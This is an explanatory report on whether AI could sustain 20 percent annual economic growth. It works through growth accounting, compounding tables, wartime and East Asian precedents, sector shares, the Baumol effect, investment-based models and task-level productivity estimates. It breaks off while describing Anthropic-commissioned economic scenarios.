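# Could AI sustain 20 percent annual economic growth, and what numbers would that require?

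## What does 20 percent annual growth mean, and has any economy managed it?

Economic growth is the yearly increase in what an economy produces. In the richest countries it has stayed at a few percent a year for well over a century. Since 2024, several people who run AI companies, or used to work for them, have suggested that AI could raise growth to 10, 20 or 30 percent. They reason that the supply of workers limits output today, and that machines able to do most of what workers do would lift that limit. Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points at most.

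Growth of 20 percent a year is in the middle of the disputed range, and its plausibility depends heavily on how long it must last. In the rest of this report, "sustained" growth of 20 percent means growth of at least 20 percent in each of ten consecutive years.

### Output, productivity and growth accounting

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Real GDP is adjusted for changes in prices, so if every price doubles and nothing else changes, real GDP doesn't grow. Statistical agencies often publish a quarter's growth "at an annual rate", which is how much the economy would grow in a year if all four quarters grew at the same rate. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), gives an annual rate of 4.3 percent for July to September 2026, which means the economy grew by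 about 1.1 percent in those three months.

GDP per person is real GDP divided by the population. A country can double its GDP by doubling its population while nobody gets richer, so the two measures can grow at quite different rates over the same decades.

Growth accounting splits the growth of output into the contributions of more labour, more capital (machines, buildings, software) and better ways of using both. It needs weights, and economists take them from incomes. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is about 60 percent in common models of the US economy, which leaves 40 percent for the owners of capital. Whatever growth the two inputs fail to explain goes down as growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the output obtained from a given amount of labour and capital together:

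growth of output = TFP growth + 0.4 × growth of capital + 0.6 × growth of labour

Suppose hours worked grow by 1 percent in a year, capital by 3 percent and TFP by 1 percent. Labour contributes 0.6 percentage points, capital 1.2 and TFP 1, so output grows by 2.8 percent, which is close to US growth in an ordinary year.

At high growth rates the formula works properly only with log growth rates (the change in the natural logarithm of output), so 20 percent a year becomes 18.2 points. If labour and capital keep growing as before, they supply 1.8 points and TFP has to supply the other 16.4. If the capital stock somehow grows as fast as output, it supplies 7.3 points, and TFP still has to grow by 10.3, about ten times its pace in the example. Both calculations count only people as labour. A machine that replaces a worker counts as capital, and if enough machines do so, capital's weight rises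 and 20 percent growth becomes easier to reach. Models that generate very fast growth do so mostly through this substitution.

### What compounding does

At 20 percent annual growth, output doubles every 3.8 years. The table applies four growth rates to an economy of 30 trillion dollars in constant prices, roughly the size of the US economy.

| Growth a year | Doubling time | After 10 years | After 15 years | After 30 years |
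|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | $37 trillion (1.2×) | $40 trillion (1.3×) | $54 trillion (1.8×) |
| 5% | 14.2 years | $49 trillion (1.6×) | $62 trillion (2.1×) | $130 trillion (4.3×) |
| 10% | 7.3 years | $78 trillion (2.6×) | $125 trillion (4.2×) | $523 trillion (17×) |
| 20% | 3.8 years | $186 trillion (6.2×) | $462 trillion (15×) | $7,121 trillion (237×) |

The ten-year figure in the bottom row is more than the whole world now produces in a year, at market exchange rates. It comes to about 550,000 dollars for each of some 340 million Americans, compared with 88,000 today. Annual output rises by 6 trillion dollars in the first year and by 31 trillion in the tenth, which is more than the entire US economy today. Because of numbers like these, the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas advise thinking about the level of output before the growth rate.

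How long the growth lasts matters more than the headline rate. If the US grew by 20 percent in one year and by 2 percent in each of the next nine, its economy would end the decade at 43 trillion dollars. Three years at 20 percent followed by seven at 2 percent would take it to 60 trillion, and ten years at 20 percent would take it to 186 trillion. A claim that AI will "bring 20 percent growth" could mean any of the three.

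### Who has predicted such growth

The 20 percent figure began in October 2024 as a hope for poor countries. It comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on what very capable AI might achieve in its first five to ten years. Amodei starts from the East Asian economies that grew by about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century, and supposes that AI advisers could help governments match or beat that record. He suggests the developing world could grow by 20 percent a year, with half coming from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He calls this "a dream scenario" and says it will not happen by default.

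According to the essay, such growth would also bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current GDP per person in five to ten years. Starting from the essay's figure of about 2,000 dollars per person, 20 percent annual growth would give 5,000 dollars after five years and 12,400 after ten, slightly below China's present level of roughly 13,000. Population growth would lower the average further.

The claim then got broader. In the interview *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (August 2025), John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, asked Amodei about his earlier talk of 10 percent annual growth. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei cited the 2024 essay for the idea that "a 10–20% sustained annual GDP growth rate may be possible". He didn't specify countries or years in that sentence, or limit the claim to the developing world as he had before.

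A month later Amodei repeated the range for "the economy" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He was answering a question about how long AI companies could go on tripling their computing power every year. He said the economy would grow much more slowly than that, so its size would eventually limit the build-out. He also worried that growth might reach 50 percent in Silicon Valley and places with social ties to it, while hardly changing elsewhere. A national average of 20 percent could therefore include regions where growth had hardly changed. He gave dates for the technology (a hunch of one to three years for AI at the level of "a country of geniuses") and for the industry's revenue (trillions of dollars before 2030), but none for GDP.

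Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of an OpenAI safety team who had founded an AI investment firm, had gone further in June 2024 in a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* raises the possibility of "economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond, quite possibly multiple doublings a year". Two doublings in a year is 300 percent growth, ten times the lowest rate in that forecast. The forecast applies only after the arrival of AI far more capable than people, which Aschenbrenner expected around 2030, and after robots can do physical work. The chapter names no country, and Aschenbrenner concedes in it that regulation and public resistance could hold down overall GDP even while less restricted industries grew explosively. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), found the essay useful but heavily reliant on speculation.

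Researchers also use roughly 30 percent as the threshold for "explosive growth". *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines it as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate.

OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, a digest of an essay by Moll and Imas, quotes the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advising people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, a remark that Elon Musk endorsed. The digest equates this with growth of 100 percent a year, but slower growth would also fit the quote. An economy growing at 20 percent a year doubles about two and a half times in a decade.

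### The historical record

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, begins *A.I. and Our Economic Future* by observing that US growth has held at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. That is the rate per person, and total output has grown faster because the population has also grown. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) puts average growth in total output since 1947 at 3.1 percent a year, as a log rate. The official index in FRED's *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* rose from 6.07 in 1929, its first year, to 121.6 in 2025, so the US economy grew twentyfold in 96 years. At 20 percent a year, the same growth would take about sixteen and a half years.

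Growth in recent decades has been slower than the average. The same index implies growth of 4.3 percent a year in the 1960s, 3.2 percent in the 1970s and 2.0 percent between 2007 and 2025. Growth in output per hour of work also fell, from 2.3 percent a year between 1947 and 2007 to 1.6 percent since, according to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington. The slowdown was hard to predict. In *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, Tim Harford (2025) imagines an economist at the end of the 1960s who sees university education spreading, computers getting cheaper and an internet coming, and predicts that growth will double. That prediction would have seemed reasonable, but growth slumped.

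The United States came closest to 20 percent growth during the Second World War. The BEA's annual series, in DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (line 1)*, shows real GDP growing by 17.7 percent in 1941, 18.9 percent in 1942 and 17.0 percent in 1943. No other year since 1930 comes close. Output rose 1.64-fold over those three years, compared with the 1.73-fold rise that 20 percent annual growth would have produced.

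Much of that growth came from workers and factories that had been idle or used for other purposes. The country entered the war with unemployment left over from the Depression. BEA's *SCB Centennial Poster 1940s* reports that the government required manufacturers to convert their factories to war production, and that most of the additional workers were women, who held 32 percent of civilian jobs by 1943. A country can put its unemployed to work only once. Growth fell to 7.9 percent in 1944, and output then shrank by 1.0 percent in 1945 and 11.6 percent in 1946 as war orders ended. Output did not pass its 1944 level until 1951.

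The war years also fall within the fastest decade of growth in the official US record, 1933 to 1943. The FRED index rose from 4.47 to 11.93 over that decade, or 10.3 percent a year, which multiplied output by 2.7. The decade began at the bottom of the Depression and ended in total mobilisation. Growth of 20 percent a year would multiply output by 6.2 in ten years, and would have to start without a large reserve of idle labour.

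Peacetime growth of around 10 percent, half the rate in question, has lasted much longer in Asia. The "several East Asian economies" that Amodei cites kept it up long enough to catch up with the developed world, and China later did something similar. Starting poor helped them enormously, because machines, production methods and export markets already existed elsewhere. A government could raise output by importing equipment, moving farm workers into factories and saving a large part of national income to pay for it. Economists call this catch-up growth, and it slows as a country nears the technological frontier, where it already uses the best known methods and has to invent better ones to grow.

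Some small oil producers have grown faster than 20 percent a year. Guyana, with fewer than a million people, began pumping oil from a large offshore field at the end of 2019, and its real GDP has grown by more than 20 percent in most years since. Foreign companies supplied the capital and technology, and Guyana could sell all its oil on the world market. An economy of 30 trillion dollars can't repeat this. To grow 20 percent, it would need 6 trillion dollars of new output in the first year alone, but all the crude oil the world uses in a year, about 100 million barrels a day, costs only about 2.6 trillion at 70 dollars a barrel.

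No large economy at the frontier has grown by 20 percent even for one year. How much this should count against the AI forecasts depends on whether the last 150 years or a longer period is the better guide to the future. Davidson points out that income per person at the frontier has grown steadily for 150 years, but growth in world output has accelerated greatly over ten thousand years. Aschenbrenner makes the same argument with a table adapted from the economist Robin Hanson. In that table, the world economy doubled every 860 years under farming, every 58 years under science and commerce from about 1730, and every 15 years under industry from about 1903.

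At 20 percent annual growth, output would double every 3.8 years. That would be another fourfold acceleration, about the same as the earlier drop in doubling time from 58 years to 15. This evidence suggests that a jump of that size has happened before, but it took more than 170 years by the table's dates, and AI forecasts generally put the next one within a decade or two.

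## How large a part of the economy would have to grow, and how fast?

An economy's growth rate is the average of its industries' growth rates, weighted by size. The economy could therefore grow by 20 percent if every industry grew by 20 percent, or if one part grew much faster while the rest kept growing at its usual rate. The second case fits AI better, at least at first, because AI already writes software but doesn't yet build houses. How fast that part would have to grow depends mostly on its size.

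An industry's size here means its value added, the Bureau of Economic Analysis's term for an industry's contribution to GDP. Value added is what an industry sells minus what it buys from other industries. A bakery's value added, for example, excludes the cost of its flour, which is already counted in the industries that produced it. Because nothing is counted twice, the value added of all industries sums to GDP.

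### Share times growth

A sector's contribution to growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate:

growth of GDP = (share of A × growth of A) + (share of B × growth of B) + …

In the first quarter of 2026, real value added grew at annual rates of 0.8 percent in private services, 4.5 percent in private goods production (farms, mines, building sites and factories) and 7.5 percent in government, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). Government was recovering from a fall the quarter before. Private services make up about 73 percent of GDP, goods production 16 percent and government 11 percent. Multiplying each share by its growth rate gives contributions of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 percentage points, and their sum matches the official growth rate of 2.1 percent.

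The information industry, which includes software, telecoms, film and data processing, supplied 0.69 of those 2.1 points with less than 6 percent of GDP, so it must have been growing about 12 percent a year. Even that rate, which is very fast for an established industry, added well under one point to the total.

Suppose one sector grows quickly while the rest of the economy grows by 2 percent a year. For the whole economy to grow by 20 percent, that sector has to grow by 2 + 18 ÷ share percent, where share is the sector's fraction of the economy. If the rest of the economy grows by 5 percent, the formula becomes 5 + 15 ÷ share.

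| Booming sector's share of GDP | Growth it needs if the rest grows 2% | Growth it needs if the rest grows 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 362% | 305% |
| 10% | 182% | 155% |
| 20% | 92% | 80% |
| 50% | 38% | 35% |
| 80% | 24.5% | 23.8% |

The same formula gives the growth rate each part of the US economy would need to raise total growth to 20 percent a year by itself, if the rest grew by 2 percent.

| Part of the US economy | Share of GDP | Growth needed if it boomed alone |
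|---|---|---|
| Information | 5.6% | 323% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 8.1% | 224% |
| Finance and insurance | about 9% | 202% |
| Education, health care and social assistance | 8.7% | 209% |
| Real estate and rental, mostly housing | 13.7% | 133% |
| Manufacturing | about 10% | 182% |
| Construction | about 4% | about 450% |
| Government | 11.3% | 161% |

Most of these shares come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Value Added by Industry* (2026) and cover various quarters of 2025 and 2026. The shares for professional services and finance are value added divided by GDP. Professional services had value added of 2,466 billion dollars in mid-2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Value Added by Industry* (2025), when GDP was 30,486 billion. Finance had value added of 2,935 billion a year later. The housing share is the 21.7 percent that YCharts' *US GDP* (2026)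 gives for finance and real estate together in the third quarter of 2025, minus finance's 8.0 percent. Manufacturing's share is from 2021 and construction's is a long-run average, so both are approximate.

No single row in the table looks like a plausible source of 20 percent growth. Information, professional services and finance, which include much of the country's desk work, together make up about 23 percent of GDP and would have to grow by 81 percent a year. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Real Value Added by Industry* (2026), finance grew by 5.7 percent in the year to mid-2026, manufacturing grew by 1.8 percent, and government shrank by 0.7 percent.

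These figures use today's shares, but a sector growing by 81 percent a year wouldn't keep today's share for long. If relative prices never changed, a sector that began with 5 percent of GDP and raised the whole economy's growth to 20 percent a year for ten years would end the decade 100 times its original size, with 81 percent of GDP. It would need 362 percent growth only in the first year, about 95 percent in the second and less after that. But customers would have to keep paying the old price while buying 100 times as much, and spend four fifths of their income on it. In fast-improving industries, prices and shares of spending have usually fallen instead.

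### Why fast-improving sectors tend to shrink

The explanation is the Baumol effect. As Harford recounts, the economists William Baumol and William Bowen first described it for string quartets. Four musicians need as long to play a quartet today as they did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now makes many times as much in an hour. Musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or few people would play for a living. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people want concerts about as much as before, a growing share of their spending goes to concerts, even though musicians' output per hour hasn't risen.

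Farming is the opposite extreme. Farm productivity has risen enormously and food has become cheap, but people haven't increased how much they eat in proportion. By 2023 farms accounted for 0.8 percent of US GDP, according to the table *U.Value added by Industry as a Percentage of Gross Domestic Product* (2024). Harford remarks that another doubling of farm productivity would barely register in the GDP statistics. Under the share formula, it would give GDP a one-time increase of at most 0.8 percent.

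Jobs are now moving towards health and social care, where output per worker rises slowly. Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025) reports that employment in the sector has grown three to four times as fast as total payrolls in the US, the UK and Japan since the end of 2023. Its author, Andy Cates, attributes most of this to ageing populations and pandemic backlogs, so it is weak evidence for the Baumol effect. The shift has the same consequence for growth whatever its cause.

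How far a sector's share moves depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily buyers switch towards whatever gets cheaper. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 percent fall in a good's relative price raises the relative quantity people buy by only about 5 percent, so spending on it falls. With an elasticity of 2, the quantity rises by about 20 percent and spending on it goes up. At exactly 1 the two movements cancel and the share stays put. In symbols:

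spending on A ÷ spending on B = starting ratio × (price of A ÷ price of B)^(1 − elasticity)

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, build the effect into a model of automation. Machines make some goods and people make the others, and the elasticity of substitution between goods is below 1 (the goods are complements). As capital accumulates, the machine-made goods become plentiful and cheap, and their share of GDP falls. But each newly automated good joins the machine-made group and raises its share. In one of their simulations, a constant fraction of the remaining goods is automated every year. The machine-made share of GDP rises and levels off at about one third, even though machines eventually make nearly all goods, and growth is steady.

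These price changes affect the growth rate in official statistics. The United States measures real GDP with a chain-weighted index, which weights each period's growth by prices from that period and the one before, then links the periods together. When a sector's products become very cheap, further increases in their quantity add little to measured growth. This is reasonable because a household that already has all the films it wants gains very little from a twentieth film service, and the low price reflects that.

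### A sector with 40 percent of GDP

Suppose that in a sector making up 40 percent of GDP, the same workers and machines produce 50 percent more each year, while in the rest of the economy they produce 2 percent more. Workers and capital can move between the two, but their total stays fixed. Prices follow costs, so each year the fast sector's price falls to 1.02 ÷ 1.5 = 0.68 of its previous level relative to the rest. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ratio of spending on the fast sector to spending on the rest is multiplied by √0.68, or 0.82, every year. With an elasticity of 2, it is multiplied by 1 ÷ 0.68, or 1.47.

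The growth rates below combine each year's improvements with the shares at the start of that year.

| Year | Share, elasticity 0.5 | Growth, elasticity 0.5 | Share, elasticity 2 | Growth, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 21% | 40% | 21% |
| 5 | 24% | 13% | 76% | 38% |
| 10 | 11% | 7% | 96% | 48% |

Both economies start with the same technology and grow by 21 percent a year. They differ only in how buyers respond when prices fall, but after a decade one is growing by 7 percent a year and the other by 48 percent.

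The low-elasticity column slightly overstates growth, because the fast sector's share falls during each year. A chain-weighted index would show growth of about 18 percent in the first year, 11 percent in the fifth and 6 percent in the tenth. After ten years, total output would be 2.8 times its starting level, compared with 6.2 times if it had grown 20 percent a year. But if statisticians valued everything at first-year prices, output in this same economy would have risen 6.2-fold. A forecaster who values future quantities at today's prices can therefore predict a decade of 20 percent growth when official GDP would show an average of about 11 percent a year.

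The slow sector makes up some of the lost growth. As the fast sector needs fewer people and machines, they move to the slow one, whose output rises by 85 percent over the decade even though its productivity rises by only 22 percent. This isn't enough to keep total growth at 20 percent. By year ten, that would require the fast sector to improve by about 170 percent a year, which would shrink its share even faster, or the rest of the economy to improve by more than 16 percent a year. With an elasticity this low, sustained growth of 20 percent requires nearly every large sector to speed up, including health care, housing and government.

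The other solution is for activities to keep moving from the slow sector into the fast one. To hold the fast sector at 40 percent of GDP in this example, activities worth about 4.5 percent of GDP would have to move every year, or about 1.4 trillion dollars in today's US economy.

The elasticity that applies to AI is uncertain. The long decline of farming's share, and of manufacturing's in many rich countries, suggests a value below 1. But those sectors made food and physical goods, which people want only in limited amounts, and AI might be able to supply almost any service. The information industry's share of US GDP rose from 5.4 percent in early 2025 to 5.6 percent at the end of that year, too small a change to settle which elasticity applies. Company spending on AI has changed much more.

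### What AI investment implies about growth

Five companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) pay for most of the world's AI data centres. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter, who works at the investment firm Point72, use these companies' spending to estimate future growth. They reason that the companies risk bankruptcy unless profits rise to match the spending, so they can infer from its size how productive the companies think AI has become.

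The five firms' capital spending rose from 155 billion dollars in 2022 to 381 billion in 2025. It is projected to reach 755 billion in 2026, based on company forecasts and an estimate for Microsoft. Wachter and Wachter estimate 1,090 billion for 2027. This spending equals 0.6 percent of US GDP in 2022, 2.4 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027. Spending in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5 percent. These ratios are approximate, since the firms report worldwide spending and some of it pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing.

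The model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. In each, output depends on capital and productivity, and firms buy equipment until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover wear and the return investors require. The amount of equipment a firm wants is therefore proportional to its productivity. If companies want 2.7 times as much AI equipment as before, they must believe that AI has become 2.7 times as productive.

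The figure of 2.7 compares the stock of AI equipment that the five firms' spending could support with the stock before the boom. AI equipment loses about a quarter of its value each year, so spending of 155 billion a year would have maintained a stock of 620 billion before the boom. To reach 2.7 times that stock, or roughly 1,670 billion, the firms would need to buy about 1,200 billion of equipment in the first year, after allowing for wear on the old stock. Replacing a quarter of the new stock in each of the next three years would cost another 1,250 billion. The total, about 2,450 billion, is almost exactly the 2,452 billion they are on course to spend between 2024 and 2027.

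Wachter and Wachter then allow for more jumps of the same size, with a 50 percent chance of one in each of 2029 and 2030. This gives three scenarios, named by the number of further jumps.

| Scenario | Probability | AI share of GDP | Growth added by AI, 2024–2030 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (none) | 25% | 8% | 5 points | 0.8 points |
| Transformative (one) | 50% | 19% | 20 points | 2.8 points |
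| "Singularity" (two) | 25% | 39% | 58 points | 8.3 points |

Before the boom, the AI sector produced about 3 percent of GDP. Even the moderate scenario adds far more than estimates based on which tasks AI can do. Wachter and Wachter cite one such estimate, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, of a 0.7 percent gain in total factor productivity over ten years.

The highest scenario, "singularity," falls well short of 20 percent annual growth. Over seven years, it adds 58 percent to the roughly 19 percent Wachter and Wachter expect from ordinary growth, and the total compounds to 8 or 9 percent a year. Growth of 20 percent a year would raise output by 258 percent over the same period. The model could, however, produce a single year of nearly 20 percent growth. When a jump occurs, AI output rises by 93 percent at once, before firms have added any equipment. If the AI sector already made up 19 percent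 of GDP, that alone would add about 18 percent to GDP. Sustaining that rate would require a jump every year.

Some industry forecasts are higher than the model's best case. Wachter and Wachter interpret Amodei's "country of geniuses" as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, which would add $52 trillion to annual output. That would take three further jumps, one more than in the "singularity" scenario. They also quote Elon Musk's forecast from May 2026 that the economy will probably double in five or six years. That means growth of 12 to 15 percent a year, which is still below 20 percent.

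After 2030, jumps arrive in the model with a probability of about 4 percent a year, which gives expected long-run growth of 6.8 percent. The economy as a whole approaches that rate only as the AI sector's share approaches 100 percent. Wachter and Wachter derive the 4 percent from the stock market. Dividends on the S&P 500 are about 1 percent of share prices, so if investors require a real return of 8 percent, they must expect dividends to grow by around 7 percent a year. The result is quite sensitive to the required return, which nobody observes directly. If investors would accept 7 percent, implied growth falls to about 6 percent.

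For long-run growth of 20 percent, the probability of a jump would have to be 12 percent a year, or roughly one jump every eight years instead of one every 25. This doesn't work in the model as it stands, because firms have a finite value only if expected growth stays below the return investors require, which Wachter and Wachter set at 15 percent for the AI sector. If growth of 20 percent were expected forever, investors would have to require a return of more than 20 percent.

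The estimate depends on companies investing sensibly, as Wachter and Wachter acknowledge. The companies' managers seem to expect the 2.7-fold jump, but managers have been collectively wrong before. In the late 1990s, for example, telecoms firms laid far more optical fibre than customers turned out to need. The companies may also each be building for a market that only one or two of them can win. Wachter and Wachter test for this by treating each company as if it expected to be the sole survivor, and the implied jump still ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. The test accounts for rivalry but not for shared optimism, which would inflate all five numbers. The estimate could also be too low if companies are cautious or hold back investment to protect a monopoly.

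These results also depend on how long the equipment is assumed to last. If AI capital wears out at 15 percent a year instead of 25, the same spending implies a jump of only 2.2. In the highest scenario, the AI share then falls from 39 to 31 percent, and the added growth falls from 58 points to about 39.

The answer on sector shares also depends heavily on a less obvious assumption. The model adds the output of the two sectors together at fixed relative prices, so AI output never gets cheaper relative to everything else and there is no Baumol effect. In the two-sector example above, a sector with 3.1 percent of GDP, an elasticity of 0.5 and costs that fall nearly twentyfold (about as much as AI productivity rises over three jumps) would raise GDP by about 5 percent in total. Even free AI would raise it by only 6.5 percent.

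That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because it treats AI as one product among many, like farm produce. Wachter and Wachter consider the boundary between sectors arbitrary and count whatever AI takes over elsewhere in the economy as part of the AI sector. An AI share of 39 percent could then include legal advice, medical diagnosis and accounting as well as computing services. At that share, the sector would need to grow by about 49 percent a year for the whole economy to grow by 20 percent. As prices fell, it could keep its share only by continuing to take over work that people do now.

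## How much work would AI have to take over each year?

To measure how much work AI takes over, economists divide the economy into tasks, such as reviewing a contract, updating a patient's chart or laying bricks. They use tasks rather than industries because AI could do a quarter of the work in a hospital, a law firm and a factory office without replacing any of them. They weight each task by what it costs, so a task that accounts for 1 percent of all wages makes up 1 percent of labour tasks, however many people do it.

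### Hulten's theorem

Suppose firms spend 1 percent of GDP on bookkeeping, and AI makes bookkeeping 20 percent cheaper. The economy can then produce everything it did before with 0.2 percent fewer resources and use the freed resources to make something else, so total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 0.2 percent. The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that multiplying spending as a share of GDP by the cost reduction gives the TFP gain for small changes in any efficient economy, however complicated the links between its industries.

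Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper that first circulated in 2024, used the theorem to forecast AI's effect on productivity. His formula has four inputs:

TFP gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those where firms use it × cost saving per task × labour share

The calculation includes the labour share because AI saves labour costs, which are only a little over half of all costs. The inputs are multiplied together, so doubling three of them raises the result eightfold, and modest disagreements about each can produce very different forecasts.

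### Why the estimates differ

Acemoglu's inputs give a TFP gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel put their own numbers into the same formula and got 0.68 points a year. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two estimates.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
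| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Cost saving per task | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

On a log scale, the first row accounts for nearly half of the tenfold gap. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a study that rated tasks one by one, while Aghion and Bunel prefer a study of the abilities each job requires, which finds that AI could do far more of the work.

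Another third comes from adoption. Acemoglu's 23 percent is the share of computer-vision tasks where a 2024 study found that AI would pay for itself at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel object that this assumes prices stay fixed for a decade. If computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, the share rises to about 50 percent in ten years, and if they fall by half every year, it reaches 80 percent. Prices have since fallen, which supports their objection. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, reports that the average price businesses pay for a million tokens, the units AI companies bill by, fell by 41 percent between March and August 2026. Some of that drop reflects a shift to cheaper models.

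The estimates of cost savings come from trials in which some workers had an AI tool and others didn't. Acemoglu averages a writing trial and a customer-service trial. Aghion and Bunel add a programming trial, where the gain was larger.

In 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs forecast a bigger boost of about 1.5 percentage points a year. Their figure is for labour productivity, which rises faster than TFP because firms also add capital. With a labour share of 60 percent, it corresponds to about 0.9 points of TFP. Their ten-year period also starts only once businesses have widely adopted AI, so slow adoption hardly reduces the result. Most of the difference between the two forecasts comes from how much work AI affects. The Goldman Sachs economists estimate that AI could replace up to a quarter of current work, while Acemoglu's inputs imply that it affects less than 5 percent within a decade.

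Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) give the most detailed of these estimates in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*. They project gains for 65 US industries, combine them in a model of the whole economy, and find that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. They assume a gain of 30 percent per task, close to Acemoglu's 27, so their much larger total must come mainly from AI reaching more tasks and firms using it more widely. Their earlier OECD paper, *Miracle or Myth?*, put the range at 0.25 to 0.6 points. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* summarises a version for the G7 countries, in which moving from slow to fast adoption raises the labour productivity gain from 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in countries like the United States.

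Filippucci and colleagues also find that the Baumol effect reduces the total gain only slightly if buyers switch readily enough between industries' products or if workers and capital can move freely. That finding applies to gains below 1 point a year and can't be extended to 20 percent growth, where productivity in different industries would diverge much further.

The 30 percent figure from Filippucci and colleagues is probably low. Their *Supplemental Appendix* reviews seven trials and corrects a mistake in how earlier forecasters read them. A worker who needs 40 percent less time per task can do 67 percent more tasks in the same time, but Acemoglu, and separately Aghion and Bunel, counted this as a 40 percent gain. With the correction, the average gain is 57 percent, or 41 percent without the programming trials. The trials also tested AI tools from 2020 to 2023, which were far weaker than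 current ones.

Better tools alone wouldn't change Acemoglu's conclusion much, though, because the amount of work AI is used for matters more. If AI made workers five times as productive at the tasks where he expects firms to use it, his formula would still give a total gain of only about 4 percent over ten years.

None of these forecasts comes near 20 percent growth. If capital grows as fast as output, 20 percent growth requires TFP to grow by about 10.3 log points a year, more than ten times the highest estimate above. Over a decade that is 103 log points, of which ordinary progress might supply 10. Under Acemoglu's formula, AI could supply the other 93 only if firms used it on every task that people do, including surgery and bricklaying, and each worker became 4.7 times as productive (0.93 ÷ 0.6 = 1.55, and e^1.55 = 4.7).

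Changes that large are far too large for Hulten's theorem to be reliable, because a task's share of spending changes as its cost falls. The formula also gives only the TFP gain and leaves out the growth from firms buying machines to do what workers did before. A forecast of very fast growth requires a fuller model and a starting point in current data.

### How much work AI does now

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI. From December 2025 to May 2026, 17 to 20 percent said yes, and 20 to 23 percent expected to be using it within six months, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Such expectations have recently been accurate. Just over 20 percent of firms expected in late 2025 to be using AI six months later, and just over 21 percent were, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis working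 paper described by TechInformed.

Some of the apparent jump in AI adoption at the end of 2025 reflects a change in the Census Bureau's survey question. Until November 2025, the bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", but it now asks about AI used in any business function, including marketing and accounting (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Other measures give higher numbers because they count something else:

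| Measure | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any business function | 18% | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 |
| Workers using generative AI for work | 41% | Nov 2025 |
| Businesses paying for AI tools, in Ramp's spending data | 56% | Aug 2026 |

The first two figures are from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. The third is from Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). Nolan reports the last, which rose by only 0.4 points that month. Weighting by employment raises the figure because large firms use AI more. In the August 2026 Census data on *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, the share of firms using AI rises from about a fifth among the smallest to more than a third among the largest.

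All of these overstate how much work AI does, because a firm that used a chatbot once in the past two weeks counts the same as one that runs its whole customer service on AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates AI use by task rather than by firm. Records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude suggest that AI is used significantly in about 14 percent of the economy's tasks, weighted by pay. Within those tasks, the paper estimates that people use AI about one time in ten. AI was therefore involved in roughly 1.4 percent of paid work in mid-2026.

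The one-in-ten figure is a judgement based on the Census surveys. Even if it were 32 percent, the employment-weighted adoption rate, the total would be only about 4.5 percent.

### The Anthropic scenarios

Korinek and colleagues wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. They examine what different assumptions about AI would imply for the US economy by the start of 2030. They don't predict growth or attach probabilities to their scenarios.

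In the model, output comes from a very large number of pieces of work, such as one review of one contract. A person or a machine does each piece, whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between pieces of work is 0.5, so they are complements. AI can make a worker more productive (augmentation) or do the work itself (automation). With automation, the income from that work goes to the owners of capital.

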